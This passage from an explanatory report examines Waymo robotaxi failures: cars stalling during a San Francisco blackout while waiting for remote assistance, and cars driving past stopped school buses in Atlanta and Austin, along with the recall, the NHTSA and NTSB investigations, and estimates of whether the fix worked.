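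The backlog must therefore have come from a sharp peak in requests, slow answers or too few available staff. If 70 was the whole team and only a third were on shift, they would have had almost no spare capacity. Waymo's cars in other cities needed help at the same time.

Communications may also have failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals. A larger team of remote assistants doesn't help a car that can't reach them, so the car needs a safe way to make decisions without them.

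Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the trouble looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. That is true of the decision to keep the service running, but the software's reliance on confirmation was also a design choice. Waymo said it hadn't paused the service at once because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations. The electricity company had also been too optimistic about when power would return.

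### When hundreds of cars make the same safe stop

Waymo's data showed 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes each in the affected area, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but it seems to have confused stoppages with cars. About 800 cars were in the area, so the average was two stoppages per car. There was roughly one stoppage for every four or five dark signals that Waymo's cars crossed that day.

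When a single driverless car can't interpret a situation, stopping is a reasonable fallback on a quiet street, but in an intersection it can block traffic well beyond the car itself. Suppose a stopped car closes a lane that carries eight vehicles a minute. After five minutes, 40 vehicles are waiting, and at 7 metres each they form a line 280 metres long. If the blocks are 120 metres long, the line runs back through two more intersections and blocks traffic on their cross streets.

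Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another. Clearing such a jam may require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car's request separately.

Companies can usually rely on a safe stop because the cars that need one are few and scattered. During the blackout, hundreds of cars had the same problem on the same evening and depended on the same remote staff. Human drivers were caught in the gridlock too, and Waymo says the outage was the main cause, but human drivers don't have to wait for a remote worker's answer at a dark signal.

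SFCTA reports that people had to retrieve Waymo's cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the blackout.

The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood, who led the hearing, compared this with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. Mayor Daniel Lurie had to contact the company's executives directly. The hotline delays made it harder to clear the cars already waiting for remote assistance.

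Waymo was slow to release figures. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that the company withheld them from the state regulator as trade secrets, and a judge later reprimanded it for refusing to disclose the number of stoppages. When Senator Markey's office asked seven operators, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often remote staff step in, all of them refused to say. Without that number, a city can't estimate how many requests for help a blackout would generate or how many remote assistants a company would need.

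### What changed after the blackout

Besides sending its cars information about outages, Waymo gave its hotline dispatchers more training and set up a triage system. "Absolutely we did not perform well in that regard," Sam Cooper, who manages its incident response, told the hearing, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. Cooper said the company now keeps a line of communication open for large events. But its representatives wouldn't tell the supervisors how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would have enough to respond faster.

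The outage information should reduce the number of requests, which is a better remedy than extra staff alone. It wouldn't help if cars stopped for some other reason. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reported that Waymo's cars had run out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco over the holiday. Uncertainty about right of way presumably didn't cause those stops.

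The company acted earlier when heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on November 18, 2026. It tracked the storm, reduced the number of cars on the road beforehand and paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. But one Waymo still blocked the flooded intersection of Oak and Cole streets, and the flooding disabled another elsewhere. Having fewer cars out limits how many can get stuck, but power cuts, unlike storms, are usually not forecast. Neither event tested how the updated software handles dark signals across a city.

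### Driving past stopped school buses

On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta came out of a side street towards the right side of a stopped school bus, where students were getting off. The bus had its red lights flashing, its stop arm out and a second arm extended at the front to keep children clear of the bumper. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered round the front of the bus and drove down its entire left side.

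NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin's school district has documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and Atlanta's schools have documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

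Waymo responded with the recall described earlier, in which worse predictions led cars to move out of another vehicle's way. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 vehicles and lists 12 citations related to the defect, for events between September 25 and November 14. None of the cars hit anyone. They had slowed or stopped for the bus, so they had apparently detected it and applied the right rule, but they then wrongly decided to set off again.

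Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October, after noticing that the company's cars were passing school buses more often. Between November 5 and 17, the company installed a fix in stages that gave priority to waiting for the bus. It decided on a formal recall only on December 2, after every car had the new software.

### Whether the fix worked

Doubts about the update began almost at once. Austin's school district told NHTSA about five more incidents in November and asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo said it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The five incidents alone don't show that the update failed, because some of the cars may not have received it yet.

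An incident on January 12, 2026, is stronger evidence that the problem went beyond the recalled defect. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus was picking up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin, a wide road with no median. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"

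An assistant in Michigan replied "No", although the school bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Four human drivers had already passed the bus. The Waymo then drove past it, and the human driver behind followed, bringing the total to six vehicles. Nobody was hurt.

The software had stopped the car correctly, and its query suggests that it had the right rule. It couldn't classify the scene with confidence, and the person who responded to the query gave the wrong answer. Changing how the software balances waiting against clearing the way wouldn't have prevented this.

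The software shouldn't automatically accept an assistant's answer. Suppose it is 95% sure that the signals are active, and assistants get 2% of these questions wrong. If an assistant answers "No", the chance that the signals are active is still (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98), or about 28%. If the software had been only 50% sure, the chance would be 2%. Waiting usually takes less than a minute, and passing could kill a child, so even a 2% chance may be too high. When the software and the assistant disagree, the car could stay where it is and ask a second person.

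Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA replaced its original investigation with a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the problem. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports. The total number isn't public. The agency hasn't yet decided whether the fix was adequate or what caused the later incidents.

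The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about two months, and the period afterwards was probably longer. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the next six months of school, 60% would have come after the fix, although the monthly rate had halved. If the fleet also grew, the rate per mile would have fallen even more. But a recall is supposed to remove a defect, and parents could reasonably expect it to do more than halve the rate at which cars drive past school buses.

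*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, but the summer holidays take up a good part of that period. A citation also requires a camera or a witness, and the first case that Waymo later linked to the defect didn't result in a citation. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a Waymo car drove past, which Waymo could calculate from its own sensor records.

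The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents and intends to recommend ways to prevent more. Koopman estimated in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the final report would take 12 to 24 months, which would put it in 2027 or early 2028.
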